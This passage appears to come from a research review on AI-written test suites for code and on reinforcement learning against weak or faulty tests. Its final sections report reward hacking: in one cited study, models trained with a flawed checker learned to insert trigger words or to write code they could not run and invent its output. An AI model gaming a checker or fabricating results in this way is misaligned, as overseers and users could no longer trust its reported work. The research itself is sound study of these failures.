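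- detection rate = wrong programs the suite rejects ÷ wrong programs tried
- verifier accuracy = problems whose suite rejects every known wrong program ÷ all problems

The detection rate is one minus the false-positive rate on these submissions. Verifier accuracy is much stricter. A suite that rejects 36 of 37 wrong programs has a 97% detection rate but counts as a failure for verifier accuracy.

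The researchers compared two ways of generating tests. In one, a model writes whole tests, with both the input and the expected output. In the other, the model supplies only inputs, and a reference solution computes the outputs. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that scores models on contest problems, gets its tests in the second way. These are the verifier accuracies on the AtCoder problems with 50 tests per problem:

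| Method | Model alone | With simple hints from human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes whole tests | 11.30% | 15.06% |
| Model writes inputs, reference solution answers | 23.36% | 27.95% |

The hints were details such as boundary values taken from people's correct programs.

Wrong expected outputs probably account for much of the gap between the two methods. The researchers could keep only a small share of the whole tests after checking them against the reference solution. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, found a similar gap on another set of contest problems. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote whole tests, only 33% of them were valid, and the suites rejected 24% of the wrong programs. When it wrote programs to generate inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the suites rejected 62%. Across the 13 models they tried, the choice of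 method usually affected the results more than the choice of model.

Even with correct outputs, fewer than a quarter of the AtCoder suites rejected every wrong submission. Adding more tests helped only a little. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of random inputs from 20 to 50 on TCGBench-Lite, a subset of 270 problems from contests since June 2024, the detection rate rose from 77.84% to 81.07% and verifier accuracy rose from 12.36% to 16.72%.

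### The saturation formula

Ma and colleagues explain this levelling off with an idea from survey sampling. A pollster learns less from ten members of one family than from ten strangers, because relatives often give similar answers. Similarly, ten tests that tend to catch the same programs provide less information than ten independent tests. The formula uses the number of tests (n), the average chance that one test exposes an error (p), and the average correlation between the tests' results (r).

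- effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)
- detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(effective number of tests)
- ceiling ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/r)

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which gives the ceiling. With r = 0.1, for example, even a million tests would be worth no more than ten independent ones. The table shows the detection rates that the formula gives when each test has a 20% chance of exposing an error:

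| Tests | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 79% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% | 52% |
| no limit | 100% | 89% | 52% |

With r = 0.1, the first 20 tests find most of the errors that any number of tests could find. With r = 0.3, even an arbitrarily large suite would miss almost half of the errors.

Ma and colleagues plotted the detection rate against the logarithm of the number of tests and found a flattening curve that matched the formula's general shape. Many other explanations would also account for such a curve, so the match only weakly supports the formula.

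### What sets the ceiling

Correlation between tests multiplies the variance of the number of tests that expose an error by 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing n by the same factor gives the effective number of tests. The derivation then treats the suite as if it contained that many independent tests and calculates the chance that all of them miss the error. Ma and colleagues describe this as an approximation. It can be a poor one, because the variance doesn't determine how often all the tests miss the error together.

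Suppose a generator draws test inputs independently, and a wrong program gives a wrong answer on a share q of them. The chance that n tests all miss the bug is (1 − q)^n. If q is above zero, this chance approaches zero as n grows, so a large enough suite will almost certainly expose the bug. If q is zero, more tests from the same generator won't help.

The fee function with the `age > 65` fault shows both cases. A generator that picks whole ages from 0 to 100 at random picks 65 about once in 101 tries. A hundred tests would expose the fault 63% of the time, and 500 would 99% of the time. A generator that picks adults from 18 to 60 and pensioners from 70 to 90 would never expose it.

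For a single program, these tests are independent, so there is no correlation to cause a ceiling. Correlation appears only when the researcher pools many wrong programs. If one test exposes a program, that program is probably easy to expose, so other tests are more likely to expose it too. For independently drawn inputs, r therefore measures how much the wrong programs differ:

- r = variance of q across the wrong programs ÷ (p(1 − p))

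Two invented pools of wrong programs show why p and r can't determine the ceiling. In the first pool, 80% of the programs fail on a quarter of the inputs, and the other 20% never fail on any input the generator produces. In the second, half of the programs fail on 10% of the inputs and half fail on 30%. Both pools have p = 0.2 and r = 0.0625, so the formula gives the same answer for both:

| Tests | First pool: 20% never exposed | Second pool: all can be exposed | Formula |
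|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 62% | 59% |
| 20 | 80% | 94% | 87% |
| 100 | 80% | over 99.9% | 96% |
| no limit | 80% | 100% | 97% |

The formula is close for five tests, but for larger suites it is too high in the first pool and too low in the second. Ma and colleagues call their result an approximate upper bound, yet the second pool exceeds it. The true ceiling is the share of wrong programs that the generator can expose at all. In practice, programs that fail on only one input in a million also count as unexposed.

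The published scores suggest that wrong submissions differ greatly in how easy they are to expose. TCGBench-Lite has about 41 wrong submissions per problem, and 50 random inputs detected 81% of them. If every submission had the same independent chance of detection, a suite would reject all 41 for fewer than one problem in a thousand, but the actual figure was about one in six. The misses must therefore be concentrated in certain problems or kinds of bug, although some problems may simply have few wrong submissions.

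Luo and colleagues show more directly that the result depends on the pool. They recorded which official tests each wrong program failed and found that most programs repeated common failure patterns. For their benchmark, they removed programs that failed more than 80% of the tests. From the rest, they chose programs whose failure patterns were not combinations of one another and overlapped as little as possible. This and other filtering left less than 2% of the original submissions.

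On 100 of these problems, LiveCodeBench-style test suites written by Claude Sonnet 4 in reasoning mode rejected nearly 100% of all wrong programs, but just over 50% of the selected ones. The selection was designed to make the programs harder to catch, so 50% isn't a better estimate of how well such suites work in practice. But the gap shows that a high detection rate can come mostly from catching the same common mistakes many times.

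The same analysis shows that if a problem has R failure patterns that are not combinations of one another, R well-chosen official tests are enough to reject every wrong program in the collection. For most problems, R was below 20, so a suite of 50 tests is usually large enough in principle. The difficulty is choosing the right inputs without having seen the wrong programs.

The ceiling also depends on the generator, since another one may produce inputs that the first leaves out. Ma and colleagues tested this by mixing random tests from different models. They scored each suite by its verifier accuracy, averaged as the suite grew to 50 tests. On Codeforces problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.201 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.169, but a mixture of their tests scored 0.263. This gain suggests that the two models' tests miss some different bugs.

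### How often generated tests repeat one another

Redundant tests still take time to run. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used CodeRM-8B, a model trained to write tests, to generate 20 tests for each problem in an extended version of HumanEval. The first five typically achieved over 85% of the mutation score of all 20. About 60% of the later assertions targeted branches where earlier tests had already killed every mutant.

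The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because easy mutants are always counted toward the early tests. Even if 20 tests were completely independent and each had a one-in-three chance of killing any given mutant, the first five would kill 87% of the mutants, and the full suite would kill nearly all of them. The 60% figure is better evidence because it concerns what the later tests check.

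Some tests are exact copies of others. In *HarnessLLM*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One wrote inputs with their expected outputs, and the other wrote code to generate inputs and check the results. On 214 contest problems, 48.6% of the first version's inputs were unique, compared with 77.1% of the second's. The models wrote tests for several candidate programs per problem, so some of the repetition probably comes from separate requests, in which a model could not see its tests from other requests.

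Asking for more tests can also make a suite worse when the model has to supply the expected outputs. In the same experiment, when the model wrote input-output pairs, its suites correctly exposed fewer bugs as the number of tests grew, because a single wrong output makes the suite reject a correct program. If each output independently has a 95% chance of being right, a suite of 20 tests has only a 36% chance of being entirely correct. This was less of a problem when the model wrote checking code, since it could reuse one check for many inputs.

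Tests can also be redundant without looking alike. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) gives the example of a task similar to the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One test asks for the third number and another for the fourth. Their inputs and outputs differ, but both tests rejected the same two of 16 candidate programs, so the second test was redundant for that set.

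Removing such duplicates is not enough to find every bug. In another example, a program has to maintain two lists and sometimes copy one onto the other. The faulty program makes both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changes the other. A test exposes this only if it copies a list, then changes one of the two, then reads the other. The program passed all 16 generated tests, although no two of those tests had the same pattern of passes and failures across the candidate programs. It failed four of the task's eight original tests. The generated tests used short sequences of operations and never combined the three steps.

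Generated test suites can be less repetitive than human ones. Pasternak and colleagues compared coding agents with developers and scored the redundancy of their suites, with lower scores meaning less redundancy. The three agents averaged between 0.150 and 0.175, and the developers averaged 0.253. An agent can see the tests it has already written, whereas a project's suite may grow over years as different people add to it. The high repetition in the other experiments may therefore come partly from sampling many tests separately, rather than from a general tendency of models.

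As on Defects4J, larger suites did not necessarily detect more faults in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*. The average suite had between 14 and 56 test functions, depending on the model.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

A model may write an especially weak suite if it fails to test for the mistakes it makes itself. Ma and colleagues compared the errors in model-written and human-written programs using principal component analysis, a method that compresses many measurements into a few coordinates. On the plot, the models' errors formed tight clusters, while the human errors were widely spread. Suites built mainly from model-generated data also missed far more of the human bugs than of the models' bugs. The researchers conclude that such suites are biased towards errors typical of models.

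The plot is suggestive, but it may compare a few models with many contestants. Programs from a few sources would probably have similar errors even if each source's programs were as varied as a typical person's. The human bugs may also be harder to detect for other reasons, such as contestants often trying a program on the sample inputs before submitting it.

People's errors also overlap, as the repeated failure patterns in Luo and colleagues' collection show. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately developed programs often failed on the same inputs. The causes included ambiguous specifications and similar design approaches. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) cites a mathematical explanation by Eckhardt and Lee. When some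 test cases are harder than others, two programs produced independently by the same process will fail together more often than if their failures were independent. The argument about correlated tests is the same, with programs and tests swapped.

Model-written programs do not all share the same faults either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. A majority vote among several of the resulting programs was more reliable on average than a single program, which would not happen if they all failed on the same inputs.

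Clustered errors would matter less if model-written test suites caught the models' own mistakes. Ma and colleagues tested this by submitting model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, which runs its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of these programs for medium problems and 40% for hard ones. The paper doesn't break these errors down by type, so some of the programs may have been too slow rather than wrong. Even so, suites like LiveCodeBench's appear to accept many incorrect model-written programs, which matters for training as well as for benchmark scores.

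One possible reason for repetitive tests is the training that turns a base language model into an assistant. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after this training on 200 general-knowledge questions, with ten answers to each. Grouping the answers by wording gave an average of 9.26 groups per question before the training and 3.58 after it. However, a base model may vary its wording without giving a different answer. The comparison also did not cover code, and no similar before-and-after measurement seems to exist for unit tests, so the link between this training and repetitive tests is untested.

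### SAGA: tests based on people's solutions and mistakes

If the problem is that models leave out certain inputs, people's programs may show which inputs are missing. Ma and colleagues built a system, SAGA, that gives a model both correct and incorrect human submissions:

1. **Correct solutions:** The model reads ten correct programs for the problem and works out which limits, special cases and boundary values they handle. It uses these to plan difficult inputs.
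2. **Incorrect solutions:** The system pairs a contestant's correct program with the same person's last wrong attempt before it. The model looks for what changed and plans inputs on which the two programs would give different results.
3. **Test generation:** The model writes Python scripts that produce the inputs, along with an explanation of the strategy and code that checks whether the inputs obey the problem's rules.
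4. **Expected outputs:** A reference solution runs on the inputs and supplies the answers.

For the fee function, the second step might pair a program containing `age > 65` with its corrected version. The two programs give different results only at age 65, so comparing them would lead the model to test that age.

The table shows results on TCGBench-Lite with 50 tests per problem, all using DeepSeek-V3. TestChain is an existing method that doesn't use human solutions. The last column is the number of distinct error patterns the tests reveal divided by the number of tests, so a higher figure means less repetition.

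| Method | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy | Distinct patterns per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestChain | 68.31% | 11.88% | 50.09% |
| Random inputs with a reference solution | 81.07% | 16.72% | 79.42% |
| SAGA with a generic prompt | 84.54% | 19.11% | 96.23% |
| SAGA, analysis of correct solutions only | 88.00% | 26.05% | 95.81% |
| SAGA, analysis of incorrect solutions only | 88.16% | 26.67% | 94.41% |
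| Full SAGA | 90.62% | 32.58% | 94.06% |

SAGA cut the share of wrong programs that went undetected from 19% to 9% and nearly doubled verifier accuracy. The generic prompt produced the most varied tests in the table but much lower verifier accuracy than full SAGA, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Choosing better inputs also helped more than adding more of them. On AtCoder problems from the full benchmark, 50 SAGA tests had a verifier accuracy of 41.33%, compared with 21.89% for 100 random inputs.

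Correct and wrong human submissions seem to provide different information. On Codeforces problems, verifier accuracy fell from 47.08% to 38.73% when the researchers removed the analysis of wrong submissions, even though they doubled the number of correct solutions to compensate.

SAGA may have an unfair advantage in these comparisons. It learns from wrong submissions to a problem, and the researchers then score it on wrong submissions to the same problem. The paper doesn't describe keeping the two sets separate. If they overlap, some of the tests target the very programs used for scoring. Overlap can't explain the whole improvement, because the version that analysed only correct solutions reached 26.05%, compared with 16.72% for random inputs.

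On 101 AtCoder problems that both SAGA and LiveCodeBench cover, with 40 tests per problem, SAGA's tests detected 93.44% of the wrong submissions and LiveCodeBench's detected 78.85%. Switching to SAGA's tests lowered the average score of the code-writing models by about 10% in relative terms. It also reversed the ranking of Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so missed errors can change which model appears better.

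Even SAGA's suites accepted at least one known wrong program for two thirds of the TCGBench-Lite problems. The method also requires correct and incorrect programs for the same task. Contest sites have plenty of these, but a developer who has asked a model for a new function usually has only one program and doesn't know whether it is right.

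## Training against weak tests on short programs: the MBPP experiment

A model trained with a weak test suite is rewarded for some wrong programs and may learn to write more of them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) tested this by training copies of a small model on the same Python exercises with two different suites. One suite had about three human-written tests per exercise, and the other had about a hundred automatically generated tests. The smaller suite rewarded many wrong programs, but after training the two sets of models did almost equally well on new tasks.

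### How GRPO uses test results

Zhang trained the models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. For each task, the model writes a group of eight programs, and each earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which compares the program with the rest of its group:

- advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

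Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the fee function. Two are correct, one has the `age > 65` fault, and five are wrong in more obvious ways. Suite B tests only ages 70 and 20, so it accepts the `age > 65` attempt. Suite C also tests age 65 and rejects it.

| Attempts | Reward from Suite B | Advantage | Reward from Suite C | Advantage |
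|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +1.29 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 with `age > 65` | 1 | +1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5 others | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |

With Suite B, training pushes the model equally towards the faulty program and each correct one. With Suite C, it pushes the model away from the faulty program, and the correct programs get a larger advantage because fewer programs pass. The exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. The values here use a standard deviation that divides by the size of the group, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does.

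The effect is worse when no attempt is correct. If the boundary fault is the only one of the eight programs that passes Suite B, its advantage is +2.65, and training reinforces only that wrong program. Suite C would reject all eight, so their rewards would be equal, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

### MBPP and MBPP+

The exercises come from MBPP, a set of 974 problems introduced by Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. Contributors wrote the problems to be solvable by beginners. According to *Dr. Boot* (2025), the descriptions are usually one sentence long and the correct solutions average 6.8 lines.

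The larger suite, MBPP+, comes from a project called EvalPlus. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe how EvalPlus generates tests, using HumanEval as their example:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, then proposes new inputs meant to reach difficult cases.
2. A program repeatedly picks an input and changes it slightly while keeping its type. For example, it adds 1 to a number, removes an item from a list or repeats part of a string.
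3. Short checks, such as a requirement that a number be positive, remove inputs that the function doesn't have to handle.
4. The reference solution runs on the remaining inputs and supplies the expected outputs.

This raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 to 764.1. The new tests caught programs such as one ChatGPT wrote to return the sorted common elements of two lists. That program passed all the original tests, but it converts the elements to a set after sorting them, which can lose the order.

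In Zhang's experiment, humans wrote the weak suite. A model and a mutation program generated the inputs for the stronger suite, and a reference solution produced the expected outputs. The experiment can therefore show the effect of training against too few tests, whoever wrote them. It is less informative about the wrong expected outputs that are common when a model writes them as well as the inputs.

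### Two arms that differ only in their tests

In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, in two arms, each for 400 steps on the same 250 MBPP tasks. In the weak arm, a program earned the reward by passing the task's original tests, which averaged 3.1 per task. In the strong arm, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+, which averaged 105.4 per task. Zhang repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which vary the programs the model samples.

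The strong arm did not also run the original tests, and the two sets of tests have none in common on 313 of the 378 tasks in MBPP+. A program could therefore earn a reward in the strong arm while failing an original test, but only a little over 1% of rewards went to such programs.

After training, the models attempted 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 problems of HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval. The generated tests checked the solutions from both arms, regardless of which test suite each arm had been trained with.

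Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions, the number of runs and the criteria for success before the results existed. Results that follow this plan are confirmatory. The rest are exploratory, because Zhang chose those analyses after seeing data, and some of the many possible analyses can look impressive by chance.

### Results on new tasks

In the main confirmatory analysis, the strong arm finished 0.20 percentage points ahead on new tasks, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any loss below 1.5 points as acceptably small. The bound was also below that margin when calculated in five other ways.

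These limits are less reassuring given how little the models improved. Training raised scores by about two points overall (2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+). A loss of 0.75 points would be around a third of that improvement, and the 1.5-point margin would have allowed a loss of most of it. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss from the weak tests, but it can't show that they preserved most of the benefit of training. The best estimate of the loss is 0.20 points, about a tenth of the improvement.

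An average over all tasks could also hide harm to some of them. In an exploratory analysis, Zhang split the 128 held-out MBPP tasks into 47 whose original tests were known to accept suspect programs and 81 others. The strong arm led by 1.60 points on the 47 tasks, and the arms barely differed on the other 81. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that lead, and a second model showed the opposite pattern, so this is weak evidence of harm.

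### Where the extra rewards went

During training, about 58.8% of programs in the weak arm earned the reward, compared with 50.4% in the strong arm. Zhang reports the difference as 8.37 points of inflation. Almost all of it comes from programs that passed the original tests but failed at least one extra test. These programs made up 8.82% of all attempts and about 15% of the rewarded ones. Zhang calls them all false positives, but "suspected false positives" is more accurate because the extra tests contain mistakes too.

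A check that needs little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would produce these programs. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang took those that passed the original tests and calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of suspected false positives among the rewarded programs during training. The correlation was still 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. On the 77 training tasks that the check flagged, 45.9% of the rewards went to suspected false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Both findings are confirmatory.

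The check probably worked so well because the model changed little during training and kept making the same mistakes. It also requires a stronger test suite, which could be used as the reward instead. The check is more useful for deciding which tests to repair first, because about half of the suspected false positives came from 18 of the 250 tasks.

To find out how many were really wrong, Zhang classified all 2,821 of them using written rules. The result, which is exploratory, was that 47.57% were wrong programs, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The interval is wide because many of the programs come from the same few tasks. Most of the others had run into a problem with the extra tests:

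- **A bug in the reference solution:** One task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution keeps the latest run instead of the longest, so 48 of the 102 extra tests expect a wrong answer. For "Aaa" they expect 0, although the correct answer is 1.
- **Invalid inputs:** Another task requires a whole number, but three of its extra tests supply decimals such as 1000000.0, which crash many correct programs.
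- **A hidden requirement:** A third task asks for the removal of names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also checks whether the rest of each name is in lowercase, so programs that follow the description fail 38 of the 111 tests.
- **An unspecified case:** One extra test asks whether an empty expression has balanced brackets, and the description doesn't settle this.

Some correct programs were also too slow for the largest inputs.

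The share of verified wrong programs was 68.84% under the first set of rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. One person made all the rulings, and another might have ruled differently in some cases. The share is about 81% when every task counts equally, so on a typical task most of the suspected false positives were wrong programs. The overall share is lower because a few tasks with defective extra tests produced many programs.

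Together, these figures mean that about 7% of the rewards in the weak arm went to verifiably wrong programs and that the strong arm's suite rejected some correct ones. Since both suites made errors, a more accurate one might have done better than either.

### Replications with two other models

Zhang repeated the experiment with two models from other developers after registering the plan for both. Before any results came in, Zhang chose to judge the replication by the DeepSeek model's results. They met all three criteria: at least 10% of the suspected false positives were verified as wrong, the check before training predicted where false positives would appear, and false positives were more common on the tasks the check flagged.

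| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the check and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of suspected false positives on flagged tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Suspected false positives verified as wrong | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |

The higher figure for Llama in the last row may partly reflect a less thorough audit. On new tasks, the upper bound on the overall loss was below 1.5 points for all three models. Llama's results on the MBPP tasks alone were too uncertain for Zhang to rule out a loss of 1.5 points.

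### Mistakes the models already made

Zhang argues that the model trained against a weak test suite kept making its usual mistakes and was sometimes rewarded for them. Zhang calls this selection rather than learning, which would have meant producing more of a certain kind of wrong program because it earned rewards.

One reason is that suspected false positives stayed a roughly constant share of rewarded programs. They made up 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, close to the 15.3% in the check before training. The share fell slightly for the DeepSeek model. The mathematical model by Rad and colleagues predicts a gradual decline as long as the test suite separates right programs from wrong ones better than chance on average, which the original MBPP tests do. A flat share doesn't contradict this prediction, because 400 steps may be too few to show a slow decline.

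The wrong programs also looked like genuine attempts to solve the tasks, and a search for signs of reward hacking found none. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 verified wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on a single wrong program.

Zhang then checked whether the errors existed before training by collecting new programs from the three untrained models on 11 tasks that kept producing suspected false positives. Among the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, the characteristic output was at least as common before training as after on nine of the 11 tasks. This evidence is weakened by the audit, which attributed most of the failures on at least five of the 11 tasks to faulty or ambiguous extra tests or to slow but correct programs, so the characteristic output on those tasks was often not a mistake. Still, five of the other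 six tasks show the same pattern.

The weak suite didn't correct these mistakes partly because correct programs and false positives in the same group get the same advantage, so nothing favours the correct ones. Some tasks also had very few correct programs. On tasks where every passing program in the check had failed the extra tests, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed results contained a program that passed both suites. For the Qwen model, in 11.9% of all groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a suspected false positive.

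To check whether the errors would spread in a longer run, Zhang conducted a further preregistered test, training new copies of the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps with three seeds per arm. The share of groups in which only suspected false positives passed did not grow for either model. The result is more convincing for DeepSeek, because the test would have missed a rise of about four points in Llama roughly 63% of the time.

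### Random noise and persistent errors

Zhang contrasts these results with the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, in which random noise at rates of up to 15% did little harm. If Suite C scores the group of eight fee functions but noise inverts all eight results 15% of the time, the advantage of a correct program is +1.73 in 85% of cases and −1.73 in the rest, for an average of +1.21. The average for a wrong program, including the one with the boundary fault, is −0.40, so training still goes in the right direction. With Suite B, by contrast, the program with the boundary fault always gets an advantage of +1.29 in this group, and more attempts don't average the error out.

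Plesner and colleagues tried several kinds of random noise at a rate of 10% and found that their effects differed. Their Qwen model's best score was 0.900 without noise, 0.891 when they inverted the results of whole groups, 0.864 when they inverted the results of individual programs, and 0.854 when they inverted individual test results. Noise applied to whole groups either keeps or reverses the order of the programs in a group, while the finer kinds can rearrange them. Each of the two lowest scores comes from only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

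*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a checker's real errors also tended to fall in the same groups, a pattern that an average error rate doesn't reveal. The errors may cluster partly because some tasks are harder than others.

Persistent errors can do far more damage than Zhang observed. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers they could check exactly, and deliberately added faults to the checker. One version accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer that contained "python". *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports accuracies of 64.3% after training with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

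The model learned to use the two words differently. With "Certainly", it put the word at the start of its answer and still worked through the sum. Once nearly every answer earned the reward, the advantages shrank towards zero and the model stopped improving. With "python", it began to write code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Those answers always earned the reward, while working through the sum earned it only when the result was correct, so training pushed the model away from doing the working.

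Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a pattern's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the pattern would have received from an accurate checker. Common patterns led to collapse when this average was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative average faded away.

The checker's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted how well the models would end up performing. In another version, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because training kept pushing their answers in one direction. Random errors mostly just slowed learning. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because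 the models learned to use another format.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results with Zhang's by separating errors a model can learn to trigger from errors it can't, and they place the MBPP errors in the second group. That may be too strong, since the wrong MBPP programs earned rewards whenever they appeared. A better explanation may be that no single habit earned rewards across tasks. Writing "python" worked on every sum, but a program that mishandles the age of 65 passes only if its task has no test for that age.

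The models also had very different opportunities to learn. Egashira and colleagues trained on 32,000 different sums, and the same word worked on all of them. Zhang's published counts imply 6,400 programs per run, or 800 groups of eight, so each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times. A model has little chance to learn a gap in one task's tests from three encounters, and even the 800-step runs would have given it only about six.

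### Small models and short runs

The small effect on new tasks therefore applies to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs, and at most a few encounters with each task, and Zhang makes no broader claim. With five seeds, the experiment could not reliably detect a true loss between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. Larger models may find shortcuts that these models could not, particularly on tasks where they can inspect or edit files. In a longer run, a model might also learn which errors a particular test suite misses.

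More capable models still write programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. In an exploratory follow-up, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 1,512 programs for MBPP tasks, and 95% passed the original tests. Of those, 15% failed the extra tests, about the same share as for the small Qwen model. Some of these failures must again come from faults in the extra tests.

The same model then judged programs without running them. Given a random suspect program and a random good one, it rated the suspect program less likely to pass about 89% of the time when small models had written the programs, but only 62% when it had written them itself. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the small models' suspect programs were all verified mistakes, while some of the model's own may be correct programs that a faulty test rejected. Still, the result suggests that asking a model to review its own work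 is a poor substitute for better tests.

Other experiments have found that better tests do make a difference. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher on competition problems after training with tests that were better at catching faulty programs. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) used the same kind of two-arm design on bugs in real software projects, and the models trained with strengthened tests were ahead at every point of comparison.

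## Training with model-written tests on competition problems: AceReason-Nemotron and Themis

Weak tests made little difference when Zhang trained small models on MBPP exercises. They may matter more on competition problems, where a program has to handle unusual inputs and also finish large ones within a time limit. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program follows each path edge by edge. This is fast on random trees, whose paths are short, so the program would pass any number of random tests. On a chain of 100,000 nodes, however, it takes about 5 billion steps.

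Such mistakes are common in existing test suites. DeepMind's CodeContests combines tests from contest sites with mutated copies of them. He et al. report that 46% of the programs that pass its tests give correct answers but are too slow for human-written tests. In APPS, another set of contest problems, with human-written tests, 60% of the programs that pass are wrong.

### Weak and wrong tests in AceReason-Nemotron

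In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained two reasoning models, starting with Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters that had learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They trained them first on mathematics and then on 8,520 competition programming problems, where a program earned the reward only if it passed every test within the time limit. The coding stage raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 44.4% to 51.8% for the smaller model and from 58.6% to 61.1% for the larger one.

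The researchers had selected these problems partly for their tests, looking for suites with edge cases and very large inputs. They also removed problems with several valid answers, because comparing a program's output with a single expected answer would reject correct programs. Two further experiments used less carefully chosen data.

In the first, they added problems with weak tests, including some from the training set of DeepCoder, an open coding model. They had found wrong programs that passed all of DeepCoder's tests for a problem but failed the official ones. Partway through training, accuracy on the evaluation problems suddenly dropped. The researchers suspect the model had learned to ignore corner cases or to write brute-force programs that were too slow.

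In the second, they added problems whose tests they couldn't verify, or whose official solution failed some of the tests. Accuracy levelled off early and stayed lower than in the first. They hypothesize that the model stopped using correct algorithms after bad tests rejected them, and then could no longer use them on new problems.

These explanations are conjectures. The paper shows the results only as curves and doesn't state which model the researchers used or how many problems they added. It also doesn't report checking the model's programs for missed corner cases or brute force. Both experiments changed the problems as well as the tests, so the added problems may have differed in difficulty or topic. A cleaner experiment would add the same problems in two training runs, one with weak tests and one with strong tests.

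The brute-force explanation is plausible, though, because it could account for a larger effect than Zhang found. Unlike the mistakes on MBPP, brute force could be rewarded on every problem whose test inputs are too small to expose a slow program, so a model could learn it as a general habit.

### How Themis keeps tests within the rules

A model can write large or unusual tests, but they may break the rules of the problem. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Themis*, have the model write programs that produce and check the inputs:

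1. The model reads the problem and writes a validator, which checks whether an input obeys the problem's limits, data types and other rules.
2. It writes a generator, with separate functions for typical, boundary and difficult inputs.
3. The validator discards inputs that break the rules. A reference solution runs on the rest and supplies the expected outputs, and Themis drops any input that the solution can't handle in time.
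4. Models of different sizes write faulty and slow programs for the same problem. Themis uses these to choose a smaller set of tests that still exposes the faults, and also keeps the shortest and longest inputs.

One problem concerns a row of up to 50 boxes of sweets, each red, green or blue. Someone has to eat a target number of sweets, at most 2,000, without choosing the same colour twice in a row. The validator checks the number of boxes, the target and the colours. The generator's boundary cases include a single box with one sweet, and 50 green boxes with one sweet each and an unreachable target of 2,000. Random changes to an existing input could easily add a fourth colour or exceed a limit.

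Ye and colleagues used Themis to write new tests for TACO, a large set of contest problems. About 40% of the problems in their version had five tests or fewer, and 27% had only one. Using DeepSeek-R1, Themis produced tests for 92.1% of the problems, and these tests rejected 95.6% of a collection of wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for TACO's own tests. When Themis used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model instead, the new tests rejected only 87.3%.

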